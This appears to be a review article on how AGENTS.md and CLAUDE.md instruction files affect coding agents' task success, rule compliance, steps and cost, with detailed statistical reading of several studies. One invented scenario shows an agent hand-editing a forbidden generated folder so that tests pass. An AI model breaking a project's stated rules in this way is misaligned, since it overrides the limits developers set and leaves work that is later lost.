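# Repository instruction files: their measured effect on coding agents' task success and rule compliance

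## What instruction files are and how their effect is measured

An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that developers put in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history) to tell coding agents how to work there. A typical file gives the command that runs the tests, explains where the main parts of the code are, and sets some rules. Some papers call it a context file or a rules file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to August 2025. Developers have since adopted it widely, although controlled studies have produced conflicting results on whether the files help.

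### Coding agents and harnesses

A coding agent is a large language model combined with a harness, a program that gives the model tools to open and edit files, search code and run commands. The model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses.

A coding agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command that runs the tests. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model, which chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Gloaguen and colleagues count each interaction with the environment as one step. The model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment, and the context window is the maximum length of that text.

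Model developers now train their models on the tools in their own harnesses, so the same model may do better in one harness than in another. A result therefore applies to the specific combination of model and harness that was tested.

A coding agent normally starts each session with an empty context, so it often lacks what a human contributor would remember from earlier code reviews, such as which commands to run and what a finished change looks like. Projects use instruction files to supply this information.

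### How the text reaches the model

The harness usually inserts the file at the start of the session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code collects every CLAUDE.md from the folder where the user starts the session and the folders above it, and joins them with the outermost first. It then delivers the text as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the harness's own standing instructions.

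An instruction file can also import another file through a line with an @ sign and a path, such as `@docs/testing.md`. Claude Code loads both files together, and imports can be nested up to four levels deep. Importing keeps a long file tidy but saves no space in the context. Instruction files in subfolders load only once the model reads or edits something in the same subfolder.

Finally, the model may have to open the file itself. For example, a CLAUDE.md may contain a plain-text instruction to read AGENTS.md but no @ import of it. The text of AGENTS.md then enters the context only if the model opens the file.

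For a long time, Claude Code read CLAUDE.md but not AGENTS.md. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude remembers your project* said so, and advised users who had an AGENTS.md to import it or link to it from a CLAUDE.md. In *Feature Request*, the GitHub user DylanLIiii asked for direct support because Codex, Amp, Cursor and other tools were settling on the shared name. Anthropic now documents that support from version 2.1.277 onwards, which *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) dates to 18 September 2026. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it.

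In experiments run before that release, if Claude Code was given only an AGENTS.md, it had no instructions in its context unless the model happened to open the file. Gloaguen and colleagues avoided the problem by writing the same kind of text to CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and to AGENTS.md for Codex and Qwen Code.

A model can load an instruction file and still break its rules. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context that the model tries to follow, with no guarantee of strict compliance, and recommends a hook (a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point) for anything that must or must not happen. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) likewise describes instructions as advisory, and permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation as enforced. An enforced block is a check outside the model that stops a forbidden action regardless of the model's output.

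### What projects write in them

Zarzycki searched GitHub for repositories that, on 16 October 2026, had at least 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity), recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of the 22,854 that matched, 6,006, or 26.3%, had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in their top folder. Adoption rose with popularity, from 23.2% in the lowest band to 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars. It also varied by language, from 13.0% of C projects to 40.8% of TypeScript projects.

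AGENTS.md is the more common name. In the repositories counted, 2,566 had only AGENTS.md, 1,052 had only CLAUDE.md, and 2,388 had both. When a repository had both, one file usually pointed to the other. CLAUDE.md pointed to AGENTS.md in 1,540 repositories, and AGENTS.md pointed to CLAUDE.md in 182. Zarzycki therefore treated a repository's two files as a single set of instructions.

The median set of instruction files has 818 words, though one in ten has more than 3,000. On average, 52.6% of a set's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions of the project, and 17.6% are references, such as a bare command or a pointer to another document. Rules most often concern code conventions, building the software and the way the agent should work. Nearly half of the sets contain a rule about checking the work before declaring it done. Prohibitions appear in 77.8% of the sets but make up an average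 of 15.8% of the binding statements. No reason is given for 74.0% of binding statements.

The split into rules, descriptions and references is less precise than its decimal places imply. Language models did the labelling, and the headline shares come from Claude Sonnet 5.5's labels for 992 repositories, which Zarzycki weighted to represent the whole population. Zarzycki also labelled 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' answers. With references left out, the human and the models agreed on rule or description in 82–83% of cases. Across all three categories, Cohen's kappa was only 0.33 to 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A list of commands with comments, for example, could reasonably be labelled a reference or a rule. The count of repositories with instruction files does not depend on this labelling, but it shows only that a file exists, and a project may have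 one without using agents much.

### An example, and two outcomes

The following invented file has one description, one directive (a rule that requires an action) and one prohibition (a rule that forbids an action).

```markdown
# AGENTS.md

The code for refunds is in `src/payments/`.

- Add a line to `CHANGELOG.md` for every bug you fix.
- Do not edit files in `src/generated/`.
```

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug that makes refunds in currencies without cents, such as the yen, a hundred times too large. An experimenter can check separately whether the agent fixed the bug and whether it followed the instruction file.

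Task success is whether the agent's repair works. Experimenters usually take a bug that the project's developers have already fixed, return the code to its state before the fix, and ask the agent to fix it. They then run tests that the agent could not see while it worked. Gloaguen and colleagues built such tests for 138 tasks. They required each new set of tests to fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. They also ran the project's existing tests that passed with that fix, so that a repair that broke something else would not count as a success. They removed the project's history so the agent could not find the fix there.

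A task counts as solved only if every test passes after the agent's change is applied to the repository. The task success rate, or resolve rate, is the share of tasks solved. Tests are an incomplete check on the work. Those in the 138 tasks covered on average 75% of the code that the developers' fixes changed, and ordinary tests don't check whether an agent added a changelog entry.

Compliance has to be scored separately from task success, one rule at a time. The compliance rate is the share of times the agent followed a rule when it applied. A program can check a rule about updating the changelog by comparing the file before and after. For rules about how the agent works, such as which command it uses to run the tests, the experimenter has to search the log of its actions. For vaguer rules, such as one that asks for readable code, a person or another language model has to judge whether the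 agent complied.

An agent can solve the task while breaking a rule, or follow every rule and fail the task. In one run on the refund task, the agent corrects a currency table in `src/generated/` by hand and adds a changelog line. Refunds are now right and every hidden test passes, but the agent has broken the rule against editing generated files, and its correction will be lost the next time the project regenerates that folder. In another run, the agent works only in `src/payments/`, adds the changelog line and leaves the generated files alone. It has followed every rule in the file, but its fix handles the yen and not the Korean won, so a hidden test for the won fails and the task remains unsolved.

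An instruction file can raise an agent's rule compliance without changing its task success rate, so a study that measures only one of them cannot show the file's effect on the other.

### Comparing like with like

To find out what a file changes, experimenters run the same agent under several conditions, or arms, that differ only in the instruction file.

| Arm | What the agent gets | What the arm is for |
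|---|---|---|
| No-file baseline | No instruction file; the experimenter removes any that exists | Shows what the agent does unaided |
| Model-generated file | A file that a language model writes after inspecting the code | Tests the common advice to let the agent draft its own file |
| Developer-written file | The file that the project's developers committed | Tests files as projects use them |
| Neutral file | A file of similar length without the rules under test | Separates the effect of the rules from the effect of having a file |

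Gloaguen and colleagues used all of these except the neutral file. To generate the model-written files, they ran each agent's recommended initialisation command (`/init` in Claude Code) on the code as it stood before the fix. Without a neutral file for comparison, a difference in results between a developer-written file and no file could come from the file's advice or simply from the extra text.

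A committed file labelled "developer-written" may have begun as a model's draft. Zarzycki found wording typical of an initialisation command in 15.8% of the instruction sets, and developers had edited most of those afterwards. Gloaguen and colleagues compared the developers' files in their own test set with generated ones and concluded from the differences that people had probably written or edited the developers' files.

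Each arm of the experiment should use the same tasks, because tasks differ greatly in difficulty and an agent given easier bugs would look better whatever the file contained. Using the same tasks also lets the experimenter compare outcomes task by task. Many tasks will show no difference, because the agent solves them, or fails them, with or without the file. Most of the information comes from borderline tasks, which a given agent solves on some attempts and fails on others. Because these outcomes vary, a single attempt per task is weak evidence. A change from failure to success may be chance, and repeated runs help distinguish chance from an effect of the file.

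Agents often do what a rule asks without being given the rule, which is called spontaneous compliance. The no-file baseline measures how often this happens. Suppose an agent with the file follows the changelog rule in 80 of 100 runs. Without the file, it notices that earlier fixes have changelog lines and adds one in 70 of 100 runs. The compliance rate is 80%, but the file accounts for only 10 percentage points of it. Prohibitions need this check even more, because an agent that never had a reason to touch `src/generated/` will appear to comply perfectly with a rule against editing it.

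### Reading the results

A change in percentage points is the difference between two percentages. If the success rate goes from 50% to 55%, it has risen by 5 percentage points, or by 10% of its starting value. Papers do not always make clear which of the two figures they report.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the file made no difference. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. When Gloaguen and colleagues compared success rates with developer-written files and with no file, p was 0.21, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. For the comparison between developer-written and model-generated files, p was 0.038. A high p-value does not prove that a file has no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one.

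A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the effect of an instruction file. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Suppose an agent attempts n tasks, once with the file and once without it, and solves b tasks only with the file and c tasks only without it. The estimated effect of the file is (b − c)/n. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is approximately √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

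With 138 tasks, b = 12 and c = 8, the estimated gain is 2.9 percentage points. The interval runs from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 9.2, so the file could be helpful, useless or mildly harmful. The margin is about 6 points either side; it would have been about 12 if each arm had used a different set of 138 tasks, with success rates near 50%. Even with the same tasks in both arms, an effect of two or three points is too small to distinguish from zero here.

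## Task success with no file, a model-generated file and a developer-written file

Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents with no instruction file, with a model-generated file and, where one existed, with the developer-written file. Neither kind of file produced a statistically significant change in task success rate compared with no file. The success rate was about 4 percentage points higher with developer-written files than with model-generated ones. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two newer agents on far fewer tasks, with three runs of each, and also found no significant effect.

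### Building CTXBENCH

Tests of coding agents usually draw on large, popular projects. SWE-bench, the standard collection, takes its tasks from GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests). Gloaguen and colleagues used a part of SWE-bench whose projects have no developer-written instruction files. To test whether such files help, they built a second collection, CTXBENCH, from 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had committed instruction files. Press reports and earlier versions of the paper call it AGENTbench.

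The tasks came from 12 Python projects on GitHub, each with an instruction file in its top folder, a test suite and at least 400 pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers can review before accepting). The projects had 5,694 pull requests in total. A pull request could become a task only if it referred to at least one issue, changed at least one Python file, and was judged by a coding agent to produce behaviour that a test could check reliably. The agent then wrote a script to install each project and run its tests, which worked for 87% of the remaining pull requests.

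Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to work from, and some were empty. The agent wrote a new description for each task from the pull request, any related issues and the developers' own fix, and was told not to reveal the solution. The new descriptions average 212 words and include details such as how to reproduce the problem and what should happen instead. Gloaguen and colleagues read all of them and found no leaked solutions.

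Most of the pull requests lacked suitable tests, so the agent also wrote the hidden tests. The researchers reviewed these by hand and edited the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks because they demanded more than the description did. For example, one generated test required a particular error message when a user tried to run a library as a program. The edited test only requires the command to fail.

On average, the developers' fix for a task changed 119 lines across two or three files, in a codebase of 3,337 files. The instruction files range from 24 to 2,003 words and average 641.

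Codex with GPT-5.2 built the tasks and was also one of the agents tested. That could make the tasks easier for GPT-5.2 than for other models, but it matters less when comparing the same agent with and without a file. The filters kept only 138 of 5,694 pull requests, about 2.4%, and favoured self-contained changes with testable behaviour. The results may apply less to work whose quality depends mostly on a project's conventions, because such work would rarely have passed the filters.

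### Agents, arms and runs

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of harness and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They used the 138 CTXBENCH tasks and SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 SWE-bench tasks from 11 popular Python projects. They ran all three arms on CTXBENCH, but only the no-file baseline and the model-generated file on SWE-bench Lite.

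Each agent attempted each task once in each arm, for a total of 1,656 runs on CTXBENCH and 2,400 on SWE-bench Lite. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0 for the Anthropic and OpenAI models and to 0.7 for Qwen. A temperature of 0 reduces the variation between runs but does not guarantee identical runs. With single runs, chance can affect the result on any one task, although averaging over many tasks cancels out some of this variation.

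The agents had web access, so they could have looked up the developers' fix. The researchers checked for this by hand and found no cases.

### Success rates

The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues. The averages in the last row weight each agent equally.

| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model-generated | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, model-generated | CTXBENCH, developer-written |
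|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Each agent's success rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and about 4 on CTXBENCH, so most differences within a row are no larger than these standard errors.

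With model-generated files, the average success rate was 0.5 percentage points lower than without a file on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and about 2 points lower on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37). The rate fell in five of the eight comparisons, in one case by only 0.1 points. The drop on CTXBENCH came from Claude Code, which solved 101 tasks without a file and 90 with the one it had generated. The other three agents together solved one more task with generated files than without.

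Developer-written files raised the average success rate on CTXBENCH by 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21). Every agent except Claude Code did better with them. The agents succeeded in 342 of 552 attempts with these files and 329 without, and Qwen Code accounts for 11 of the net gain of 13. Its model was the weakest of the four, and a weaker model may have more to gain from written guidance. But Qwen Code was also the only agent run at the higher temperature, and with one run per task, its gain could be due to chance.

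The only significant difference in success rates was between the two kinds of file. The agents solved 342 attempts (62.0%) with developer-written files and 319 (57.8%) with model-generated ones (p = 0.038). In their introduction, Gloaguen and colleagues describe this difference of 4.2 percentage points as a margin of 7%, which is the relative increase. Elsewhere they use the percent sign for percentage points, including in their rounded figures of 2.4 and 2 for the difference between each kind of file and no file.

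The two kinds of file can differ significantly from each other when neither differs significantly from no file because their averages lie on opposite sides of the baseline, which makes the gap between them larger than either one's distance from it. The evidence for this gap is moderate at best. The researchers made four comparisons of success rates, and more comparisons mean more chances of a low p-value by luck. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, would require p to be below 0.0125. GPT-5.2 also solved the same number of tasks with its own generated files as with the developers' files. The result gives some reason to prefer a developer-written file to a model-generated one, but it doesn't show that either is better than no file.

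### Variations on the experiment

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran ablations, which change or remove one element to see whether it accounts for the result. In several, they tested whether better model-generated files would have helped.

To test whether the poor results came from weaker models writing poor files, the researchers had Codex with GPT-5.2 write the files for every agent. Compared with files from each agent's own model, these files raised success by an average of 2% on SWE-bench Lite and lowered it by an average of 3% on CTXBENCH. On each benchmark, the change was in the same direction for all the models. The opposite results on the two benchmarks give no general reason to use a stronger model to write the files. A stronger model may write better files for popular projects that it already knows well, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

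The prompt used to generate the file made no consistent difference either. The study compared the prompts behind the initialisation commands of Codex and Claude Code. Claude Code did better with files from the Codex prompt than with files from its own. Both GPT models did better with the Codex prompt on SWE-bench Lite but worse with it on CTXBENCH.

Gloaguen and colleagues sorted the CTXBENCH results by the number of words in the file and found no clear relationship between length and task success. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that shortens or lengthens the same file, because long and short files may come from different kinds of project.

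Most of the generated files contained an overview of the code, advice on tools and advice on testing. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 deleted one of these three parts at a time, and Codex with GPT-5.2 attempted all the tasks again. The table below shows the success rates, with p-values for the comparison with the full file.

| Version of the model-generated file | CTXBENCH | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
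| Full file | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Without testing advice | 66.7% (p = 0.80) | 57.7% (p = 0.099) |
| Without the overview | 62.3% (p = 0.15) | 54.2% (p = 0.73) |
| Without tooling advice | 63.8% (p = 0.31) | 53.7% (p = 0.85) |

None of the deletions changed success significantly under McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose outcome differed between the two versions of the file. The largest change was on CTXBENCH, where removing the overview lowered success by 5.8 percentage points, or eight tasks. That would be a meaningful loss if it were real, but the same deletion had almost no effect on SWE-bench Lite. Removing the testing advice appeared to help on SWE-bench Lite and to hurt slightly on CTXBENCH.

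Model-generated files did help when the project had no other documentation. The researchers generated the files as usual, then deleted every other `.md` file, the example code and the `docs/` folder from the CTXBENCH projects before the agents began. They left out Claude Code because of its cost. For the remaining three agents, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7% and did better than the developer-written ones. An agent can normally read the same information in a project's README, so a generated summary adds little. The experiment suggests that an initialisation command is more useful in a project with little documentation, although the gain is again small for single runs.

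The detailed task descriptions may also have left less for the instruction files to add. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the CTXBENCH style, success without a file rose from 57.0% to 70.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 30.3% to 46.9% for Qwen3-30B-Coder. With the original descriptions, adding a model-generated file lowered success by 2 points for GPT-5.2 and raised it by 2 points for Qwen. With the detailed descriptions, adding the file lowered success by 4 points for GPT-5.2 and 2 points for Qwen. Chance could explain differences of this size. But developers often give an agent a sentence or two instead of a 200-word specification, and CTXBENCH does not measure how much an instruction file helps in that case.

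The researchers also checked whether the models had already seen the solutions in training, which would leave little for a file to add. They divided the CTXBENCH tasks by whether the developers' change came before or after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, and found no consistent difference between the two groups. But the earlier group was small for most of the models, with 17% of the tasks for Sonnet 4.5, 40% for GPT-5.2, and 12% (about 17 tasks) for each of the other two. Only a very large effect would have been visible in a group that small. No single project showed a significant effect either, but the projects averaged fewer than 12 tasks each, so the same limitation applies.

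### How the published claim changed

Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in their February 2026 abstract that instruction files "tend to reduce task success rates". For a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they described the result as "no improvement". In the current version, they write that the files do not generally improve success, and they report p-values that show no significant effect in either direction. Their laboratory's web page for the paper has the stronger wording that the files "generally reduce" success.

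These statements appear to be based on much the same data. InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* (March 2026) reported a 3% reduction in task success with model-generated files and a 4% increase with developer-written ones. Those figures match the current CTXBENCH averages if they are relative changes. A fall from 59.6% to 57.8% is a relative decrease of 3%, and a rise from 59.6% to 62.0% is a relative increase of 4%.

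Other press reports treated the 4% as percentage points, which overstates the gain. The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* and Deitelhoff's *AGENTS.md*, on the German technology site heise, both reported a gain of about 4 percentage points for developer-written files. The actual gain was 2.4 points. Deitelhoff's article also concluded that automatically generated files lower success rates, but neither that loss nor the gain with developer-written files was significant. InfoQ also gave the agent's model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it was Sonnet 4.5.

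One developer quoted by InfoQ reached the opposite conclusion to the researchers. The developer argued that instruction files are most useful for specialised knowledge that a model lacks and cannot quickly infer from the code, and that such knowledge is common in private company projects but rare in public ones. If files of mixed quality bring a 4% gain in small, recent public projects, the developer reasoned, good files must be far more valuable in large projects.

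The first part of this argument is reasonable, but CTXBENCH cannot test it because it contains only public projects. The second part relies on a gain that may be due to chance. CTXBENCH projects are also larger than the developer assumed, with an average of 3,337 files and a minimum of 151. Separate evidence supports files that supply missing knowledge or guidance tuned to the agent. The Decoder mentions that agents clearly benefited in a test by the software company Vercel, which gave them current information about its web framework that was absent from their training data.

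### A smaller study with repeated runs

Khatri, an independent researcher, published a study in July 2026 that used newer models and ran every task three times in each arm. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5.

He considered about 40 repositories, looking for Python projects with a single AGENTS.md whose coverage and detail he rated good or excellent. Six met all his criteria, and he had the budget for three. He used pdm, a Python package manager (477-word instruction file), firebase-admin-python, a toolkit for a cloud service (1,236 words), and opshin, a compiler for a specialised programming language (248 words). Part of his list came from the repositories that Gloaguen and colleagues had used, and opshin is also in CTXBENCH, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

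The tasks came from pull requests that the projects had already accepted. Khatri gave the agent the developers' own description of the change and used the tests from the pull request as hidden tests. This avoids the model-written descriptions and tests of CTXBENCH. Codex attempted 17 tasks, and Claude Code attempted 15 of them because the other two would have exceeded the budget.

In every arm, Khatri removed AGENTS.md from the repository and controlled what the agent received in its place:

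- With no file, the agent had only the code and the task.
- In the always-on arm, the agent received the full text of AGENTS.md at the start. For Claude Code the text went into the system prompt, and for Codex it went before the user's request.
- In the on-demand arm, the repository contained a folder of short documents about the project, and a hint told the agent to consult them when needed.

In the larger study, the always-on arm is the closest equivalent to a developer-written file, though Claude Code normally delivers such a file slightly differently. The on-demand arm is harder to interpret because its content varied by project. For opshin, the folder held the same text as AGENTS.md, but for the other two projects it held automatically generated guides roughly 10 and 18 times as long. A difference between the two arms could therefore come from the content as well as from how the agent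 received it.

Three runs of each task in three arms gave 288 valid runs. Khatri excluded three further runs of Claude Code that crashed or ran out of time before he could test the code. The pass rates were as follows.

| Arm | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | Codex, GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% (24 of 45 runs) | 58.8% (30 of 51 runs) |
| Always on | 55.6% (25 of 45 runs) | 56.9% (29 of 51 runs) |
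| On demand | 55.6% (25 of 45 runs) | 52.9% (27 of 51 runs) |
| p-value across the arms | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The always-on text changed each agent's total by one run. The largest difference in the table is 5.9 points, or three runs, between Codex with no file and Codex with the on-demand documents.

Khatri computed the p-values by repeatedly shuffling the labels of the three arms within each task and counting how often the shuffled results differed at least as much as the real ones. The p-value of 1.00 for Claude Code follows from the arithmetic and is not strong evidence that the file had no effect. Claude Code passed 74 runs in total, split 24, 25 and 25 among the three arms. This is the most even split possible, so every shuffle produces a difference at least as large. Khatri calls the value close to mechanical because most tasks passed every time or failed every time, and shuffling their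 labels changes nothing.

He also looked at four tasks that were borderline for Codex. Codex passed 58% of its runs on these tasks with no file and 42% in each of the other arms. With 12 runs per arm, that is a difference of two runs, so it's no evidence that the file did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

Khatri then reran two tasks that agents had narrowly failed and that seemed most likely to benefit from knowing the project's conventions. Both agents attempted each task three times in each arm, for 36 more runs. Codex failed all 18 of its attempts. Claude Code failed every attempt at the opshin task. On the firebase task, it passed two of three runs with no file, one of three with the file always on, and none with the on-demand documents. He thinks the agents lacked the skill to write the change correctly, and that no fact about the repository would have helped. Two tasks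 are too few to generalize from.

Both studies cover Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. Khatri describes the larger study as a test of Claude agents only, but three of its four combinations used models from other companies. The larger study is therefore closer to a check on Khatri's results than his description implies.

### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

The high p-values in both studies do not rule out real effects, and confidence intervals indicate how large those effects could be. For developer-written files on CTXBENCH, p = 0.21 means that the average gain of 2.4 points is about 1.25 standard errors from zero. This puts the standard error at about 1.9 points and the 95% interval between a loss of roughly 1 point and a gain of roughly 6. The same calculation for model-generated files gives an interval from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 2. These intervals are approximate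 because they are calculated from rounded figures.

These results don't rule out a 4-point improvement, which might be enough for a developer to decide to write a file. They do make a 15-point improvement very unlikely, at least on average across these agents and tasks.

Showing that a file has no meaningful effect requires an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, δ, for the smallest effect that would matter in practice. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the true effect, Δ, is zero. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as the margin:

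- ordinary test: assume Δ = 0, and look for evidence of a difference
- equivalence test: assume Δ ≤ −δ or Δ ≥ δ, and look for evidence that the effect is smaller

The usual method is two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a loss of δ or more, and the other tests whether they rule out a gain of δ or more. If both succeed, the effect lies within the margin. In practice, the researcher can check whether the confidence interval fits between −δ and δ. The rough interval for developer-written files, from −1 to 6 points, would fit within a margin of 10 points but not 5, so it would support a claim of "no large effect" but not "almost no effect".

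Khatri used this approach with a 95% interval. He drew new samples at random from his tasks, allowing repeats, and measured how much the differences between arms varied across samples. Every difference stayed within 10 points for Claude Code and within 15 points for Codex.

These bounds are wide. With no file, Codex passed 58.8% of its runs, so a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 74% with a file would fall within the 15-point margin. The bounds are also less reliable than they appear, because drawing repeatedly from 15 or 17 tasks cannot represent kinds of task that are missing from the sample. Khatri calls them descriptive, not a powered claim of equivalence, meaning that the study was too small to establish equivalence reliably. His simulations indicate that more than four in ten studies of this size would fail to detect even a true effect of 30 points, and that detecting a 10-point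 effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

The files may also affect agents differently even when the average effect is close to zero. With developer-written files, Qwen Code's success rate on CTXBENCH rose by 8 points and Claude Code's fell by 3. Gloaguen and colleagues ran each task only once per arm, so we can't tell from their results whether the files helped one agent and hindered the other.

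## Changes in the agent's steps, time and cost

Instruction files had no clear effect on how many tasks agents solved, but they changed how the agents worked. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents with a file took more steps, ran more tests and cost more. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex finished sooner and produced less text when a project had an instruction file, but did not test whether its code was correct.

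### Steps and cost

The table shows the average number of steps and average cost (in US dollars) per task in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues. The costs for Qwen Code are estimates because the researchers ran its model on their own hardware.

| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model-generated | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, model-generated | CTXBENCH, developer-written |
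|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4 steps, $1.30 | 57.2 steps, $1.51 | 40.7 steps, $1.15 | 46.5 steps, $1.33 | 45.3 steps, $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 12.5 steps, $0.32 | 12.7 steps, $0.43 | 12.1 steps, $0.38 | 13.1 steps, $0.57 | 13.6 steps, $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 40.9 steps, $0.18 | 45.2 steps, $0.22 | 40.6 steps, $0.18 | 46.9 steps, $0.20 | 46.6 steps, $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 29.7 steps, $0.12 | 32.2 steps, $0.13 | 31.5 steps, $0.13 | 34.2 steps, $0.15 | 32.8 steps, $0.15 |

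Model-generated files added an average of 2.45 steps on SWE-bench Lite and 3.92 on CTXBENCH, and raised cost by an average of 20% and 23%, respectively. Developer-written files added 3.34 steps. The researchers report 19% as the largest cost increase from developer-written files, but their per-agent figures show that 19% is the average and that the increase for Codex with GPT-5.2 was 42%.

These differences are much clearer than the differences in success rate, with p-values for steps and cost ranging from less than 0.00001 to 0.029. Steps and cost also provide more information per run than a pass or fail, because they can differ even when the agent solves the task in both arms, for example in 40 steps in one and 47 in the other.

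The added steps don't explain all of the added cost. For GPT-5.2 on CTXBENCH, model-generated files increased the number of steps by 8% and the cost by 50%. The model receives the whole conversation again at every step, so a long test log that the agent reads early adds to the cost of every later step. The model also receives the instruction file each time, but Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between the file's length and the cost of a task. They conclude that the work the agents did in response to the file explains the increase better than its length does.

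### What the agents did differently

To find out what agents did in the additional steps, the researchers used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to label each shell command with the tool it ran and its purpose. With an instruction file present, agents ran more tests and code-quality checks. They also searched, read and wrote more files.

Agents used the tools that the files named. They ran uv, a Python package and environment manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to a single project, the averages were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Some of this gap could exist because a project whose file names uv probably depends on it anyway. But agents also used these tools more with a file than without one on the same tasks. It is therefore unlikely that success rates stayed flat because agents failed to follow instructions.

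The GPT models also produced more reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work through a problem before acting. With model-generated files, the increase was 22% for GPT-5.2 and 14% for GPT-5.1 mini on SWE-bench Lite, and 14% and 10% on CTXBENCH. With developer-written files, it was 20% and 2%. Gloaguen and colleagues take this as a sign that instructions make tasks harder, since both models reason for longer on tasks that are difficult for them. But an agent that must also run a style checker and a test suite has more to reason about, even if the bug is no harder to fix.

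The researchers got the best evidence that particular instructions raise costs by deleting one part of the model-generated files at a time. For Codex with GPT-5.2, deleting the testing advice cut the average cost from $0.47 to $0.37 on CTXBENCH (p = 0.023) and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.0035). Deleting the tooling advice cut the cost to $0.27 on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.0012) but made almost no difference on CTXBENCH. The full-file costs in this experiment are lower than those in the table above, although the success rates are identical, so it is safer to compare costs only within the same experiment.

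Reading one document can also lead an agent to read another. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of how agents use technical documents, found that this happened with a probability of 0.27. Agents used instruction files more than any other kind of documentation. They were about a quarter as likely as expected to run tests immediately after consulting a document (ratio 0.23, confidence interval 0.08 to 0.45). This is compatible with the increase in testing that Gloaguen and colleagues observed, because they counted tests over the whole run rather than only those soon after reading.

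### Why more work need not solve more tasks

More testing helps only if the tests catch mistakes the agent would otherwise miss. An agent that misunderstands a bug may write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and its faulty change will then pass them.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of prompts that encourage an agent to write new test files or discourage it from doing so. The researchers ran four models on 500 SWE-bench tasks with the revised prompts and compared the results with existing runs that used the standard prompt. The number of tasks each model solved differed by 0 to 13, and none of the differences was significant, but resource use changed substantially for three of the models.

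*When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study of AI agents in chip-design research, includes some of the results for individual models. Encouraging GPT-5.2 to write tests increased its output tokens by 19.8%, but the number of solved tasks stayed at 359. Discouraging new test files reduced input tokens by 49.0% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 32.9% for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, while their success rates fell by 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points. The tests may have had some value, but they used many tokens for a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

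Chen and colleagues found that the agents' test files contained more statements that printed values than statements that checked them, so many of the files could have caught few errors. These results apply only partly to instruction files, which may tell an agent to run the project's existing tests instead of writing new ones. Existing tests can reveal that a change has broken another part of the program.

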